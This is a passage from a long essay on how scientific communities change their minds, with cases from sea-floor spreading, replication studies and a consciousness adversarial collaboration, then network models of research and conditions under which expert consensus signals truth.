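Fred Vine, a graduate student at Cambridge, and his supervisor Drummond Matthews proposed a test of Harry Hess's idea that new sea floor forms at ocean ridges and spreads outwards. Their paper appeared in *Nature* in September 1963. Ships had found that the sea floor is magnetised in stripes, which make the field above it alternately slightly stronger and weaker. Geologists also had growing evidence that the Earth's field reverses from time to time, so that north becomes south. Vine and Matthews reasoned that if Hess was right, each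 strip of new floor would record the direction of the field when it cooled, so the stripes on one side of a ridge should mirror those on the other. The Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley had the same idea, but two journals rejected his paper that year.

The proposal attracted little attention at first. Vine and Matthews had little data for judging whether the stripes were symmetrical, and nobody had dated the reversals well enough to predict how wide the stripes should be. Some of the best-informed sceptics worked at Columbia University's Lamont Geological Observatory, which had a huge collection of ocean data. Its director, Maurice Ewing, did not believe in drift. In 1965 two Lamont scientists, James Heirtzler and Xavier Le Pichon, argued in print that the magnetic data did not support Vine and Matthews.

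Late that year the research ship *Eltanin* sailed across the ridge between the Pacific and Antarctica on its nineteenth cruise. Walter Pitman, a graduate student at Lamont, plotted the magnetic readings in early 1966. On the profile now called Eltanin-19, the pattern on one side of the ridge mirrors the pattern on the other, down to small wiggles, for hundreds of kilometres. Geologists in California had meanwhile used lava on land to date the reversals, including a short one about a million years ago. The widths of the stripes matched these dates if the sea floor had moved away from the ridge on each side at a steady 4.5 centimetres a year.

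A rough calculation shows why the matching stripes were much stronger evidence than a matching coastline. Suppose a sceptic thinks the stripes come from random differences in the rock, and that any one edge has a 1 in 4 chance of lining up with an edge on the other side. The chance of ten independent edges all lining up is then about one in a million, whereas a spreading sea floor would make it very likely. Someone who had put the odds of drift at 1 to 1,000 should now put them at nearly 1,000 to 1 in favour.

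That reasoning assumes the profile is genuine. When Pitman showed it to Joe Worzel, a senior Lamont scientist, Worzel told him that it finished off sea-floor spreading because it was too perfect. Other evidence soon made an error in the profile an unlikely explanation. Neil Opdyke, also at Lamont, found the same sequence of reversals in stacked layers of ocean-floor mud, where spreading plays no part. The Canadian geophysicist Tuzo Wilson had predicted that if the sea floor is spreading, the two sides of the faults that cut across the ridges should slide in the opposite direction to the one most geologists expected. Lynn Sykes, a Lamont seismologist, tested this using earthquakes and found that they did.

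Heirtzler changed his mind within weeks and published the profile with Pitman in December 1966. Le Pichon recalled telling his wife that the conclusions of his thesis were wrong, and by 1968 he had published one of the first calculations of how the Earth's large plates move. Ewing held out longer. At a conference in New York in November 1966 he asked the Cambridge geophysicist Edward Bullard whether he really believed "all this rubbish", but by 1967 he was publishing on how sediment fitted a spreading sea floor. As with stomach ulcers, much of the evidence that changed sceptics' minds came from people they had no reason to distrust, and at Lamont their own ship collected it.

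Opinion changed quickly after that. Sea-floor spreading dominated the American Geophysical Union's meeting in April 1967, and a 1977 survey by Matthew Nitecki and colleagues found that nearly nine in ten geologists thought plate tectonics, the theory that grew out of it, at least fairly well established. Many geologists who worked on land could not judge magnetic profiles themselves and trusted the geophysicists. Jeffreys never accepted that continents move, though he lived until 1989, more than twenty years after most of his colleagues had stopped arguing about it.

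Ziman credited this change to a younger generation, and Vine and Pitman were students. But Hess, Wilson and Bullard were all close to 60 in 1966, and Wilson had opposed drift until about 1960. The sociologist Peter Messeri studied when geologists accepted the theory and found that older ones had, if anything, accepted it sooner. Sobchuk and Beheim suggest that this was because older geologists had more secure jobs and risked less by holding an unorthodox opinion. The case counts strongly against Planck, but it is an unusually favourable one, because few fields get evidence as clear as Eltanin-19.

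### Psychologists and failed replications

Ordinary results change people's minds by smaller amounts, which are harder to see from outside. McDiarmid (2021) measured these changes directly in his University of Alabama doctoral dissertation, *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*. He and his colleagues asked psychologists to read summaries of up to three published studies that large teams were about to repeat, and to estimate the chance that each effect was real and more than trivially small. Twelve to eighteen months later, the psychologists read the replication results and gave new estimates. The analysis covered 1,096 psychologists who had completed both stages, after exclusions that were mainly of people who had misunderstood key questions.

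McDiarmid then used Bayes' rule to calculate how far each person should have moved, given their starting estimate and assuming they trusted the replication. When the new results should have lowered confidence, the average estimate fell from 63% to 28%, but the calculation gave 5%. When they should have raised confidence, the average estimate rose from 68% to 80%, but the calculation gave 97%.

The psychologists who lost confidence treated a disappointing replication as evidence of roughly 4 to 1 against the effect, but the calculation put it at about 30 to 1. The calculation assumes that the replication can be trusted, which may explain much of this gap. If a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the replication was flawed and would have found nothing even if the effect were real, the evidence is only about 4 to 1 against. The psychologists may therefore have made a reasonable allowance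 for error. But those who rated the replications most highly also lowered their confidence less than the calculation required, to 17% rather than 4%.

McDiarmid found little sign that the psychologists were protecting favourite ideas. They did not become much harsher about a replication's methods once they knew that its result was unwelcome, and those who had most wanted an effect to be real lowered their estimates more than others. But they had also started out more confident, and among people who started at the same level, the invested ones changed their estimates very slightly less. Expertise in bias made no difference. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about intellectual humility changed their estimates slightly more.

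The psychologists in this study were mostly judging other people's work, and the researchers had shown them the replication results. Mitroff's three stubborn moon scientists had more to lose by changing their minds. Many participants also dropped out between the two stages, and those who stayed may have been more open to correction.

The kind of evidence also matters to psychologists. In *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2023) showed researchers invented sets of results and found that a close repeat of an experiment changed their belief in a theory more than a looser test of the same idea. Reformers had hoped preregistration would matter too, but whether the repeat was preregistered made no difference.

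Published papers give a less encouraging picture. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy, in "Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones" (2021), looked at studies from psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science* that three large projects had tried to repeat. Papers whose findings failed to replicate had on average about 150 more citations than those that held up, and the gap did not narrow in the years after the failures. Only 12% of later citations of the failed findings mentioned the failure.

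Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers are less strict with surprising results, which people also like to cite. Citing a paper does not prove belief in it, and a few famous papers can greatly raise average citation counts. Even so, it is hard to see why so many authors would leave out a failed replication they knew about and took seriously. Together with McDiarmid's results, this suggests that psychologists respond to contrary evidence when they read it, but that many never read it.

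### Two theories of consciousness

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and fix their predictions in advance, so neither side can ignore the result or reinterpret it freely. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who promoted the method, did not expect it to convert many people. The largest adversarial collaboration so far concerns how the brain produces conscious experience.

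One side supports integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi developed and Christof Koch has championed. On this theory, consciousness is a network's power to influence itself as a whole, and its supporters think this network lies mainly towards the back of the brain. The other side supports global neuronal workspace theory, whose best-known advocate is Stanislas Dehaene. In Dehaene's theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely in a sudden burst of activity called ignition, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is essential for this.

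Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), including Dehaene, Koch and Tononi, published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Researchers who favoured neither theory, working as the Cogitate Consortium, collected and analysed the data. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in *Nature*.

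The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown clearly for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and pressed a button when they saw particular targets. The researchers scanned 120 of them with functional MRI, recorded magnetic fields outside the heads of another 102, and recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of 34 patients with epilepsy. For the two larger groups, they used a third of the data to settle their methods and kept the rest for the final test.

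| Question | Integrated information | Global workspace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the content of an experience? | Mainly in the back of the brain | Also in the prefrontal cortex | Category (such as face or object) in both; orientation clearly only in the back |
| How does the brain keep it going? | Activity in the back lasts as long as the image | The front ignites when the image appears and again when it vanishes | Category lasted in the back, orientation did not; the front responded at the start but not at the end |
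| Which areas work in step? | Areas in the back, throughout | Front and back, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither; a later measure found brief links, which suits the workspace theory |

The worst result for the workspace theory was the missing burst of activity when a picture vanished. The person's experience changes at that moment, so the workspace ought to update. The theory predicted responses at both the start and the end of a picture, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed that pattern. The method could detect it, as it did in ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain, and many prefrontal electrodes had responded when the same pictures appeared.

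Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchrony among areas at the back of the brain, because it says that the connections in a network determine what it experiences, but this synchrony was not found. This failure is less clear-cut, because only 12 of the electrodes lay in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Ferrante and colleagues nevertheless call it the most direct challenge to the theory. They had also set lenient criteria, so that a theory could pass the test on duration, for example, if its prediction held for any one feature of the pictures.

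Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory pointed to the lasting activity at the back of the brain and blamed the missing synchrony on too few electrodes. Dehaene's side pointed to the burst at the start, and argued that participants may have paid no conscious attention to the moment a picture disappeared. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that supporters of the workspace theory have also published their own interpretation of the data. These replies may be correct, but both sides had approved the tests in advance and might have raised such worries then. The plan allowed theorists to respond this way, as Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment tested where each theory locates consciousness in the brain, and a theorist can change the location and keep the central idea, much as Lakatos described.

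People outside the consortium drew conclusions too. The consortium released its first results in June 2023. *The Consciousness of Neuroscience*, a comment on them, judged that integrated information theory had not won but that its rival had done worse. In September 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained that news coverage of the experiment had presented the theory as leading and well tested, although the experiment had not tested its core claims. Supporters of the theory rejected the charge.

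The collaboration has at least kept the two sides testing their theories together. In February 2026, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues published *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, which describes planned experiments on monkeys and mice. These animals allow recordings that are rarely possible in people. Koch and Tononi are among the authors, as is Lionel Naccache, who developed the workspace theory with Dehaene.

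## How much stubbornness helps a research community?

The scientists behind the two theories of consciousness kept their theories after the experiment contradicted parts of both. That doesn't necessarily harm the field. If all researchers responded to evidence in the same way, they might switch to the same idea at once, leaving nobody to find out whether the one they dropped was better. Philosophers have built mathematical models and computer simulations to work out how much stubbornness a research community needs.

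### Dividing the work

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines the chemists of Europe on the morning of 23 April 1787. The evidence gives a probability of 0.51 to the old theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and 0.49 to Lavoisier's new chemistry. At noon Lavoisier does an experiment that swaps the two figures. If every chemist works on the more probable theory, the whole profession switches theories as soon as the news arrives. Each chemist has behaved reasonably, but Kitcher calls the community badly run because, with the evidence so evenly balanced, it should have had people working on both theories.

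Kitcher then does the sums for an invented molecule whose structure many chemists want to know. They can use X-ray photographs, which are more likely to succeed, or guess at the structure by building models. In one version of his calculation, each extra person adds less than the one before:

chance that a method succeeds with n people = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly extra people bring it near that ceiling. Suppose there are 20 chemists, p is 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for models, and k is 0.2. Kitcher assumes that at most one of the methods can work, so the two chances can be added. If all 20 use X-rays, the community has a 59% chance of finding the structure, and the last few chemists add almost nothing to it. The best division, 12 on X-rays and 8 on models, raises the chance to nearly 79%.

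Chemists will never divide themselves like this if they just choose the better method, but they might if they want a prize. Suppose everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. If all 20 use X-rays, each has about a 2.9% chance of winning. One who leaves to build models alone has a 5.4% chance, so she leaves, and others follow until 15 are using X-rays and 5 are building models. At that point nobody gains by switching, and the community's chance of success is 76%, not far below the best possible.

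Ambition works less well when a method is hopeless until several people work on it, because no single chemist gains by switching to it and the community can stay stuck on X-rays. Kitcher suggests that powerful laboratory heads can help, because they take their students with them when they switch.

Kitcher also thinks that perseverance and personal loyalty can keep people working on a neglected idea. His example is Alexander du Toit, who went on defending continental drift in the 1930s. Even if the geophysical arguments made that unreasonable, geology was better off because he did it. Kitcher does not think the difference between believing a theory and pursuing it solves the problem by itself. Someone who wants only to reach the truth would normally pursue the theory she thinks more probable. Working on the other one makes sense once she considers what her colleagues are already doing.

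Miriam Solomon has proposed a more general rule, which the philosopher Boaz Miller describes in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*. Researchers should divide among theories in proportion to each theory's successes, so a field should agree completely only in the rare case where one theory has all the successes. Critics reply that Solomon does not explain how a field could bring about this division.

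### Credit for being first

The scientific reward system may already do some of this. Scientists credit whoever makes a discovery first and give almost no credit to a rival who makes it a week later. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that this apparently harsh rule benefits society. A second discovery of the same fact adds little, so society does best to reward only the first. Researchers who know the rule weigh a project's chance of success against the credit they could expect from it, so more of them join the promising project, but some work on others.

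The argument depends on the credit reaching the right person. Rubin and Schneider point out in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* that it often does not. In 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's supposed proof that no deterministic theory could underlie quantum mechanics, but hardly anyone noticed. John Bell found the same flaw in 1964, and physicists credited him.

Rubin and Schneider simulated a field of 100 scientists in which two people make the same discovery at the same time. Everyone else credits whichever discoverer they hear about through their closest contacts, and a discoverer wins the prestige if two-thirds of the field credits her. When one social group had entered the field later than another, members of the established group won 42% of the contests between the groups, lost 17%, and tied the rest. The simulated scientists were equally able and had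 no prejudice about whom to credit, but members of the established group won more often because they had more contacts. If people expect to lose the credit for what they find, the hope of credit is a poor predictor of where they will work, and the division of labour may be far from the best one.

### Zollman's network

In Kitcher's model everyone knows how good each method is. Usually researchers have to find out by trying, and they stop trying a method that looks bad. In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, simulated this with a model that he took from two economists, Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Researchers know how often an old method succeeds. A new method is either slightly better or slightly worse, and they don't know which. The simulation runs as follows:

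1. Each researcher starts with a random credence that the new method is better.
2. In every round, those whose credence is above 0.5 test the new method a fixed number of times. The others use the old method, which teaches them nothing about the new one.
3. Each researcher sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to.
4. She updates her credence on all of these results by Bayes' rule.
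5. The simulation stops when nobody is testing the new method, or when everyone's credence in it is above 0.9999.

In Zollman's simulations the new method really is better, so a community that stops testing it has made a mistake it can never correct.

A small example with a larger difference between the methods shows how this happens. Suppose the old method succeeds 50% of the time and the new one either 60% or 40%. Six researchers sit in a circle, with Ravi and Lena opposite each other. Ravi's credence that the new method is better is 0.60, Lena's is 0.65, and the other four have a credence of 0.45. Only Ravi and Lena test the new method, ten times each.

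The new method's true success rate is 60%, but Ravi gets only four successes in ten trials. A result that bad or worse happens about one time in six. Each success multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 and each failure by 0.4/0.6, so the four successes cancel four of the failures, and the remaining two failures give a likelihood ratio of 0.44. Ravi's odds fall from 1.5 to 0.67, a credence of 0.40, so he stops testing. Lena gets five successes, which leaves her credence unchanged.

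If everybody sees every result, Lena also sees Ravi's unlucky ones, and her confidence in the better method falls from 0.65 to 0.45. She stops testing it too, as would anyone who had started below 0.69. Nobody tests the better method again.

If each person sees only the results of the two people beside them, Lena never hears about Ravi's failures. Her confidence stays at 0.65, so she tests again. Her most likely result is six successes, which raises her confidence to 0.81 and her two neighbours' from 0.45 to 0.65, so they start testing too. Lena isn't stubborn, but not knowing about Ravi's failures keeps her testing, as stubbornness would.

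Zollman compared three arrangements: a circle, a circle with one member whom everyone can see, and a network in which everyone sees everyone. The plain circle found the better method most often and the fully connected network least often. In a rerun of the model with ten researchers, the circle succeeded about 97% of the time and the full network about 89%. Zollman also tested every possible network of up to six people, and those with more links tended to be less reliable.

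In a circle network, accurate results spread as slowly as misleading ones, so the group takes longer to reach an answer. Zollman found that among six-person networks, a small gain in reliability could mean a large delay. He thinks the right balance between reliability and speed depends on how urgently people need an answer.

In 2010 Zollman tried stronger initial opinions instead of fewer links. A strong opinion works like a large number of earlier results. After seeing 8 successes in 12 trials, someone whose opinion counts as much as 10 earlier trials, half of them successful, raises their estimate of the success rate from 50% to 59%. If the opinion counts as much as 100 such trials, the estimate rises only to 52%. When opinions were very strong, the fully connected network became the most reliable, because its members kept testing long enough to gather good evidence and all of them saw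 it. But when researchers were very stubborn and also saw only their neighbours' results, some communities still disagreed after 10,000 rounds.

Zollman concluded that a community needs "transient diversity", in which people keep trying different methods for a while and then agree. Lakatos wanted much the same when he let researchers protect a young programme. Zollman's example was Palmer's ulcer study, but a later search of the ulcer literature casts doubt on how much that study mattered.

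### How rarely fewer links help

In Zollman's simulations, a new method succeeded 50.1% of the time and an old one 50% of the time. Researchers would need about a million trials to distinguish a gap that small from random variation. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports reruns of the model with other values, at least 10,000 for each setting.

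With ten researchers doing 1,000 trials a round, the circle's advantage over the full network was under two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51% of the time. At 52.5%, there was no advantage. The advantage was also smaller in larger communities. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original tiny gap between the two methods' success rates, the circle found the better method every time and the full network found it 99.1% of the time. But the circle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the full network.

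Limiting communication helped only when there were few researchers, their batches of data were small and the two methods were almost equally good. The effect in Ines Moreau's yeast is far too large to fit these conditions. Rosenstock and colleagues add that the advice would be odd even where it works, because the people with the least data would have to share the least.

One suggestion is to let everyone see all the evidence and make sure that people keep testing. A field could agree on how much data it needs before anyone gives up on a method. In the example of the six researchers, ten trials of a method that succeeds 60% of the time will give a misleading result about one time in six, while a hundred trials will do so about one time in sixty.

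Some researchers could also keep trying the method they think is worse. Rosenstock and colleagues describe a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which researchers do this at random. The circle did better when they did it 5% of the time, but the full network did better when they did it 35% of the time. Researchers who are willing to explore on their own are less likely to be misled by other people's unlucky results.

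There is a little evidence from people. In a 2008 experiment that Rosenstock and colleagues cite, Winter Mason and his colleagues had groups search for high payoffs, and the less connected groups seemed to do better on the harder searches. This fits the idea that links do harm mainly when a problem is difficult, but a laboratory game is very different from a scientific field.

### Stubbornness about the evidence

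Everyone in Zollman's network reports results honestly and learns from them. In 2015 Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner added a biased agent who never updates her beliefs and whose results favor the worse method, as a drug company's trials might favor its own product. They found that one such agent can prevent the honest researchers from ever settling on the truth, because she goes on producing misleading results however much good evidence the others collect.

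Rosenstock and colleagues report that networks with more links do better when some researchers are biased. This is probably because a researcher in a circle hears from only two colleagues, so a biased neighbour supplies a large share of what she knows, whereas in a full network that neighbour is one of many sources. Limiting communication to protect a field from unlucky results would therefore make it easier for an interested party to mislead its members. Holman and Bruner also found that it helps if researchers can choose whom to trust.

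Most people's bias is milder. Nathan Gabriel and Cailin O'Connor modelled confirmation bias by making researchers more likely to ignore a result the less it fits what they already believe. Even if Lena had seen Ravi's four successes in ten in the circle of six, she might have ignored them and kept testing. Gabriel and O'Connor found that a moderate bias often helps a community learn, because it keeps people from abandoning a good method after one unlucky result. A stronger bias does harm because people ignore evidence that they are wrong.

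This fits the evidence from psychology fairly well. The psychologists in McDiarmid's study lowered their confidence after failed replications, but by less than the calculation required, and a community of such people would not drop an idea after one failed replication. The three moon scientists whose positions hardly moved in three years are closer to Holman and Bruner's agent, except that nobody accused them of producing slanted data. A colleague who won't be persuaded may do a field some good if others can trust her data, but the case for tolerating her is much weaker once her convictions affect what she reports.

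### Copying what seems to work

In Zollman's model researchers share data, but in real fields they also copy each other's ideas. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, simulated this copying. Each scientist samples an artificial world and trains a small neural network, which serves as her theory of that world. Sometimes she copies part of a colleague's theory. She can judge a theory only by how well it fits the data she and her colleagues have collected, but Louis and Dubova could also check it against the rest of the artificial world.

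Across 2,301 simulations, the scientists overrated their own theories, especially on complicated problems. When they strongly preferred to copy whatever looked most successful, the gap between apparent and real success grew. They dropped poor theories quickly, but explored fewer possibilities and missed better ones. Scientists who adjusted their copying to make their theories look as good as possible ended up with worse theories.

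*Better than Best* describes simulations in which researchers search for good solutions to a complicated problem. Groups did better when their members moved to any solution better than their own than when they always copied the best one available. Moving to any better solution kept several approaches going for longer, while always copying the best could lead everyone to settle on a mediocre solution and stop looking.

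Such variety is worth keeping only for a limited time. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that anything that keeps researchers on different paths can also delay agreement on a theory that works. In medicine, this delay harms patients. Hentschel's trial of antibiotics for ulcers had such clear results that continuing to prescribe only acid-reducing drugs for the sake of variety would have harmed people.

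### Holding two theories at once

A community may also look stubborn when its members are only being careful. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated the dispute over phlogiston. A solid should lose mass when burned if burning releases phlogiston, but gain mass if burning takes in oxygen. Each simulated chemist has a degree of confidence in each theory.

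In one simulation, 16 simulated chemists first saw solids lose mass, and then the modellers reversed the evidence. The chemists did not switch to the oxygen theory immediately, because the new results had to outweigh all the old ones. They became uncertain for a while, then confident again. Kuhn described a similar pattern in fields that enter a crisis, but these chemists behaved this way without dogma or conversion.

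In another simulation, eight chemists could see only how much gas was used up in burning, and eight others could see only the change in mass. The two theories, phlogiston and oxygen, started with the same prediction about the gas. When the groups shared only what each theory predicted, the gas group favoured phlogiston and the mass group favoured oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen.

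The gas group changed its view because the others' confidence reflected evidence it could not see. Relying on others' confidence works only if people report it honestly. In a field full of people who overstate their case in public, as one of Mitroff's moon scientists did, a mistake could spread in the same way.

### What the models leave out

The researchers in these models don't criticise one another. They pass on results, copy theories or report how confident they are, but they never question how a result was obtained, such as by asking whether Ravi's flasks were at the cool end of the water bath. In Zollman's network, bad results come only from chance, so more trials will correct them. More trials would not have corrected Palmer's ulcer study, because the stain was at fault. We can therefore learn little from these models about the criticism of background assumptions, which Longino thought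 most important.

Zollman names other simplifications in his model. The researchers already know the few success rates the new method could have, so they can never discover one that nobody had considered. They also learn nothing about the new method by testing the old one. In many fields evidence arrives whatever people believe, as the *Eltanin*'s magnetic readings did, and a community in such a field is much less likely to give up too early.

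Nobody has measured where real fields fall among all these settings. A small group running expensive experiments on a slight effect might resemble Zollman's circle, but Rosenstock and colleagues think too little is known about how closely the model matches real research to expect the same result in any particular field. Zollman (2025) similarly concludes from the research as a whole that the shape of a network has no simple relationship to what its members come to believe. Very different networks can help or hurt, depending on the problem. The models can therefore show that some stubbornness can help, but not how many dissenters a funding agency should support.

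The networks in Zollman's model are also closed. Nobody retires, no students arrive, and an idea that everyone has dropped never returns. Real fields have outsiders, like the newcomers who entered a subject after a famous scientist died, and people who come across evidence without looking for it, as Robin Warren did with stomach bacteria.

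## When is agreement a sign of truth?

Modellers know which method is better in their simulated worlds, so they can tell whether a community has settled on the right answer. An outsider who hears that nearly all specialists agree, such as a patient, a judge or a biologist reading about geology, can't check the answer that way or weigh the evidence herself. She has to decide how strong a sign of truth their agreement is.

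### Condorcet's jury

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that a crowd can be far more reliable than its members. Suppose judges vote on a question with two possible answers, each judge is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right 65% of the time with three judges, about 75% with 11, and about 98% with 101. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, adding judges makes the majority less reliable, and with 101 it is right about 2% of the time.

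Of 101 independent judges of this quality, about 61 would be right, and a vote of 98 to 3 would almost never happen. So when 97% of specialists agree, either the evidence makes their question much easier than Condorcet's, or something other than the evidence has pushed them toward the same answer.

Judges can lose their independence without speaking to one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, they need only share evidence, a method or a set of concepts, or sit in the same hot and noisy room. If 101 pathologists had each examined Eddy Palmer's stomach slides alone and voted in secret, nearly all of them would have reported no bacteria, because the stain hid them. The pathologists might be right about most slides, but on these, adding more pathologists would only enlarge the wrong majority. Condorcet's promise of near-certainty therefore fails for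 real groups, though larger groups may still tend to do better than smaller ones.

According to *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Clemen and Winkler worked out in 1985 how many independent experts a group with shared influences is worth:

equivalent independent experts = J / (1 + (J − 1) × r)

Here J is the number of experts and r is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone always makes the same error. With a correlation of 0.3, 100 experts are worth 100 / 30.7, or about three, independent experts, and a thousand are still worth about three. If the correlation falls to 0.1, 100 experts are worth about nine. Clemen and Winkler had in mind experts who estimate a quantity, so the formula applies only roughly to yes-or-no questions. But it gives an outsider a reason to care more about how varied a group is than how big it is.

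### What should the agreement look like?

The philosopher Aviezer Tucker argued in 2003 that an outsider should ask what best explains an agreement. Shared knowledge is the best explanation if nobody forced the members to agree, if they have no common interest, ideology or bias that could account for it, and if there are many of them. Tucker compares this to a controlled experiment, in which the subjects should share nothing but the treatment. He writes, in a passage quoted in Vridar's *How to recognize a trustworthy consensus* (2025), that small groups "can never be sufficiently heterogeneous" to rule out hidden bias. Most believers in N-rays were French, so they would have failed this test.

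Different people can also reach the same false belief for different reasons. Miller points out that leaders of the world's orthodox religions disagree about the most basic doctrines yet all reject homosexuality, and that this agreement is no evidence that they are right. Geologists who rejected continental drift also had partly different reasons. Some trusted a calculation about the Earth's crust, some believed in land bridges, and some disliked Wegener's way of arguing.

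*When is consensus knowledge based?* (Miller 2013) sets stricter conditions. The people who agree must share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their terms. Several kinds of evidence must seem to support the same conclusion. The group must also be socially diverse, including, for example, both publicly and privately funded researchers.

The requirement about terms is easy to underestimate. Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel, in *Explicating different ways of consensus making*, recount that the biochemist Peter Mitchell published a table showing growing support for his theory of how cells capture energy. Sociologists who looked more closely found that the version everyone accepted contained so little that even scientists strongly opposed to the theory could endorse it.

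To explain why social diversity is a separate requirement, Miller imagines that studies of populations, animals and cells all find second-hand smoke harmless, but that tobacco companies funded every one. The evidence is varied, but the conclusion may still be false. Jacob Stegenga disagrees that social diversity is needed, because he thinks good rules for weighing evidence can serve the same purpose. His rules are to include all the available evidence, to limit how freely assessors can interpret it, and to judge it by several criteria. He thinks too much diversity can make it harder to get assessors to interpret the evidence the same way. Stegenga could reply that relying on the tobacco studies would break his first rule if the companies had hidden unwelcome results. But outsiders cannot see unpublished studies, though they can often find out who funded the published ones.

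Scientists sometimes appear to agree when they do not. Miller uses the historian John Beatty's example of a 1956 report on atomic radiation by the US National Academy of Sciences. The geneticists who wrote it disagreed seriously about safe doses and hid their disagreement. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim authority over radiation safety, and they thought the public could not cope with uncertainty. Nobody coerced them, but they shared an interest in seeming to agree.

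The hardest condition to meet is Miriam Solomon's rule that a field should agree completely only when one theory has all the successes. She also doubts that expert meetings help produce a justified consensus. She argues that the "consensus conferences" the US National Institutes of Health ran on medical questions usually came too late, after researchers had already agreed. Kosolosky and Van Bouwel reply that she examined only two of more than 150 conferences in detail. They also distinguish agreement among researchers from agreement on what to tell the public. An American conference in 1977 and a Danish one in 1983 reached different conclusions about breast cancer screening, and countries can differ on such advice because their resources and values differ.

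Solomon's condition is not much use to outsiders, because to apply it they would have to know which theory has the successes. Miller raises a similar problem for Oreskes, who in 2007 defended the climate consensus by listing the marks of a good theory, such as making successful predictions and surviving attempts to refute it. If a minority theory had those marks, her argument would support that theory instead, so the consensus adds nothing to her argument.

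### Counting to 95%

Peter Vickers, a philosopher at Durham University, thinks outsiders should judge a scientific claim only by how much scientists agree on it, not by the evidence. In *What is future-proof science?*, Vickers (2022) calls a claim future-proof if it will last as long as science does. He thinks a claim qualifies when the relevant community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of its members would call the claim a scientific fact. He says scientists have never overturned a claim that met these conditions, though they have had plenty of opportunity. In Durham University's *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, he describes claims that scientists could later check with better instruments. Chemists agreed that the benzene molecule is a hexagonal ring, for example, and microscopes have since shown that it is.

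Vickers's claim about history is hard to test because nobody surveyed physicists in 1850 or geologists in 1940. Anyone estimating how many of them agreed already knows who turned out to be right. Vickers can exclude the belief in fixed continents because geologists in South Africa were more open to drift. Newton's law of gravity is a harder case, since physicists treated it as exact until Einstein replaced it. Vickers could answer that nineteenth-century physics was small and mostly European, but that would exclude nearly every old consensus and leave mostly recent claims, which have had the least time to be proved wrong.

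A survey by Vickers, Adamo and colleagues shows another difficulty. In June 2023, for *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, they asked 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries whether they agreed with a single statement, that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Of the 6,807 who answered, 93.2% agreed, too few for the statement to count as a fact by Vickers's own standard.

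Lack of expertise does not explain the disagreement, since 93.5% of the physicists agreed. Vickers and colleagues suggest that some scientists think nothing in science is beyond reasonable doubt, and that others enjoy disagreeing. One participant said the virus triggers the disease but lifestyle and other illnesses also cause it. A few respondents may have clicked "Strongly Disagree" carelessly because it was the first option on the screen. Agreement was 95.2% before a reminder email brought in slower respondents.

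Coda Story reports that in a less successful earlier trial, scientists asked about the colour of grass argued over whether colour belongs to the grass or depends on the person looking at it. Surveys like these can probably distinguish 93% agreement from 60%, but a two-point difference may only reflect the wording or the timing of an email.

### Why a few dissenters can be reassuring

Tucker counts an agreement as a consensus only if no expert dissents. Miller thinks this is too strict, because there is plainly a consensus that HIV causes AIDS, though a few scientists still deny it. Dellsén goes further in *Consensus versus Unanimity*, arguing that an outsider should often trust 97% agreement more than 100%. People conform much less once a single person dissents, so complete agreement may mean that researchers adopted the majority's view without examining it.

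Some invented figures show how this could work. Suppose that in one field out of five, everybody follows the first few people to take a position. Such a field unanimously accepts a claim 60% of the time if it is true and 40% of the time if it is false. In the other four fields, people judge for themselves:

| Outcome in a field that judges for itself | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
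|---|---|---|
| Everyone accepts it | 10% | 0.1% |
| Nearly everyone accepts it, with a few dissenters | 40% | 1% |

If an outsider knew that the members of a field judged for themselves, unanimity would have a likelihood ratio of 100 and near-unanimity a ratio of 40. But she does not know this, and in this example most unanimous fields are ones where people followed the crowd. Across all five fields, unanimity has a ratio of only about 2.5, while near-unanimity still has one of 40. With these figures, near-unanimity is a better sign of truth than unanimity unless people follow the crowd in fewer than about one field in 250.

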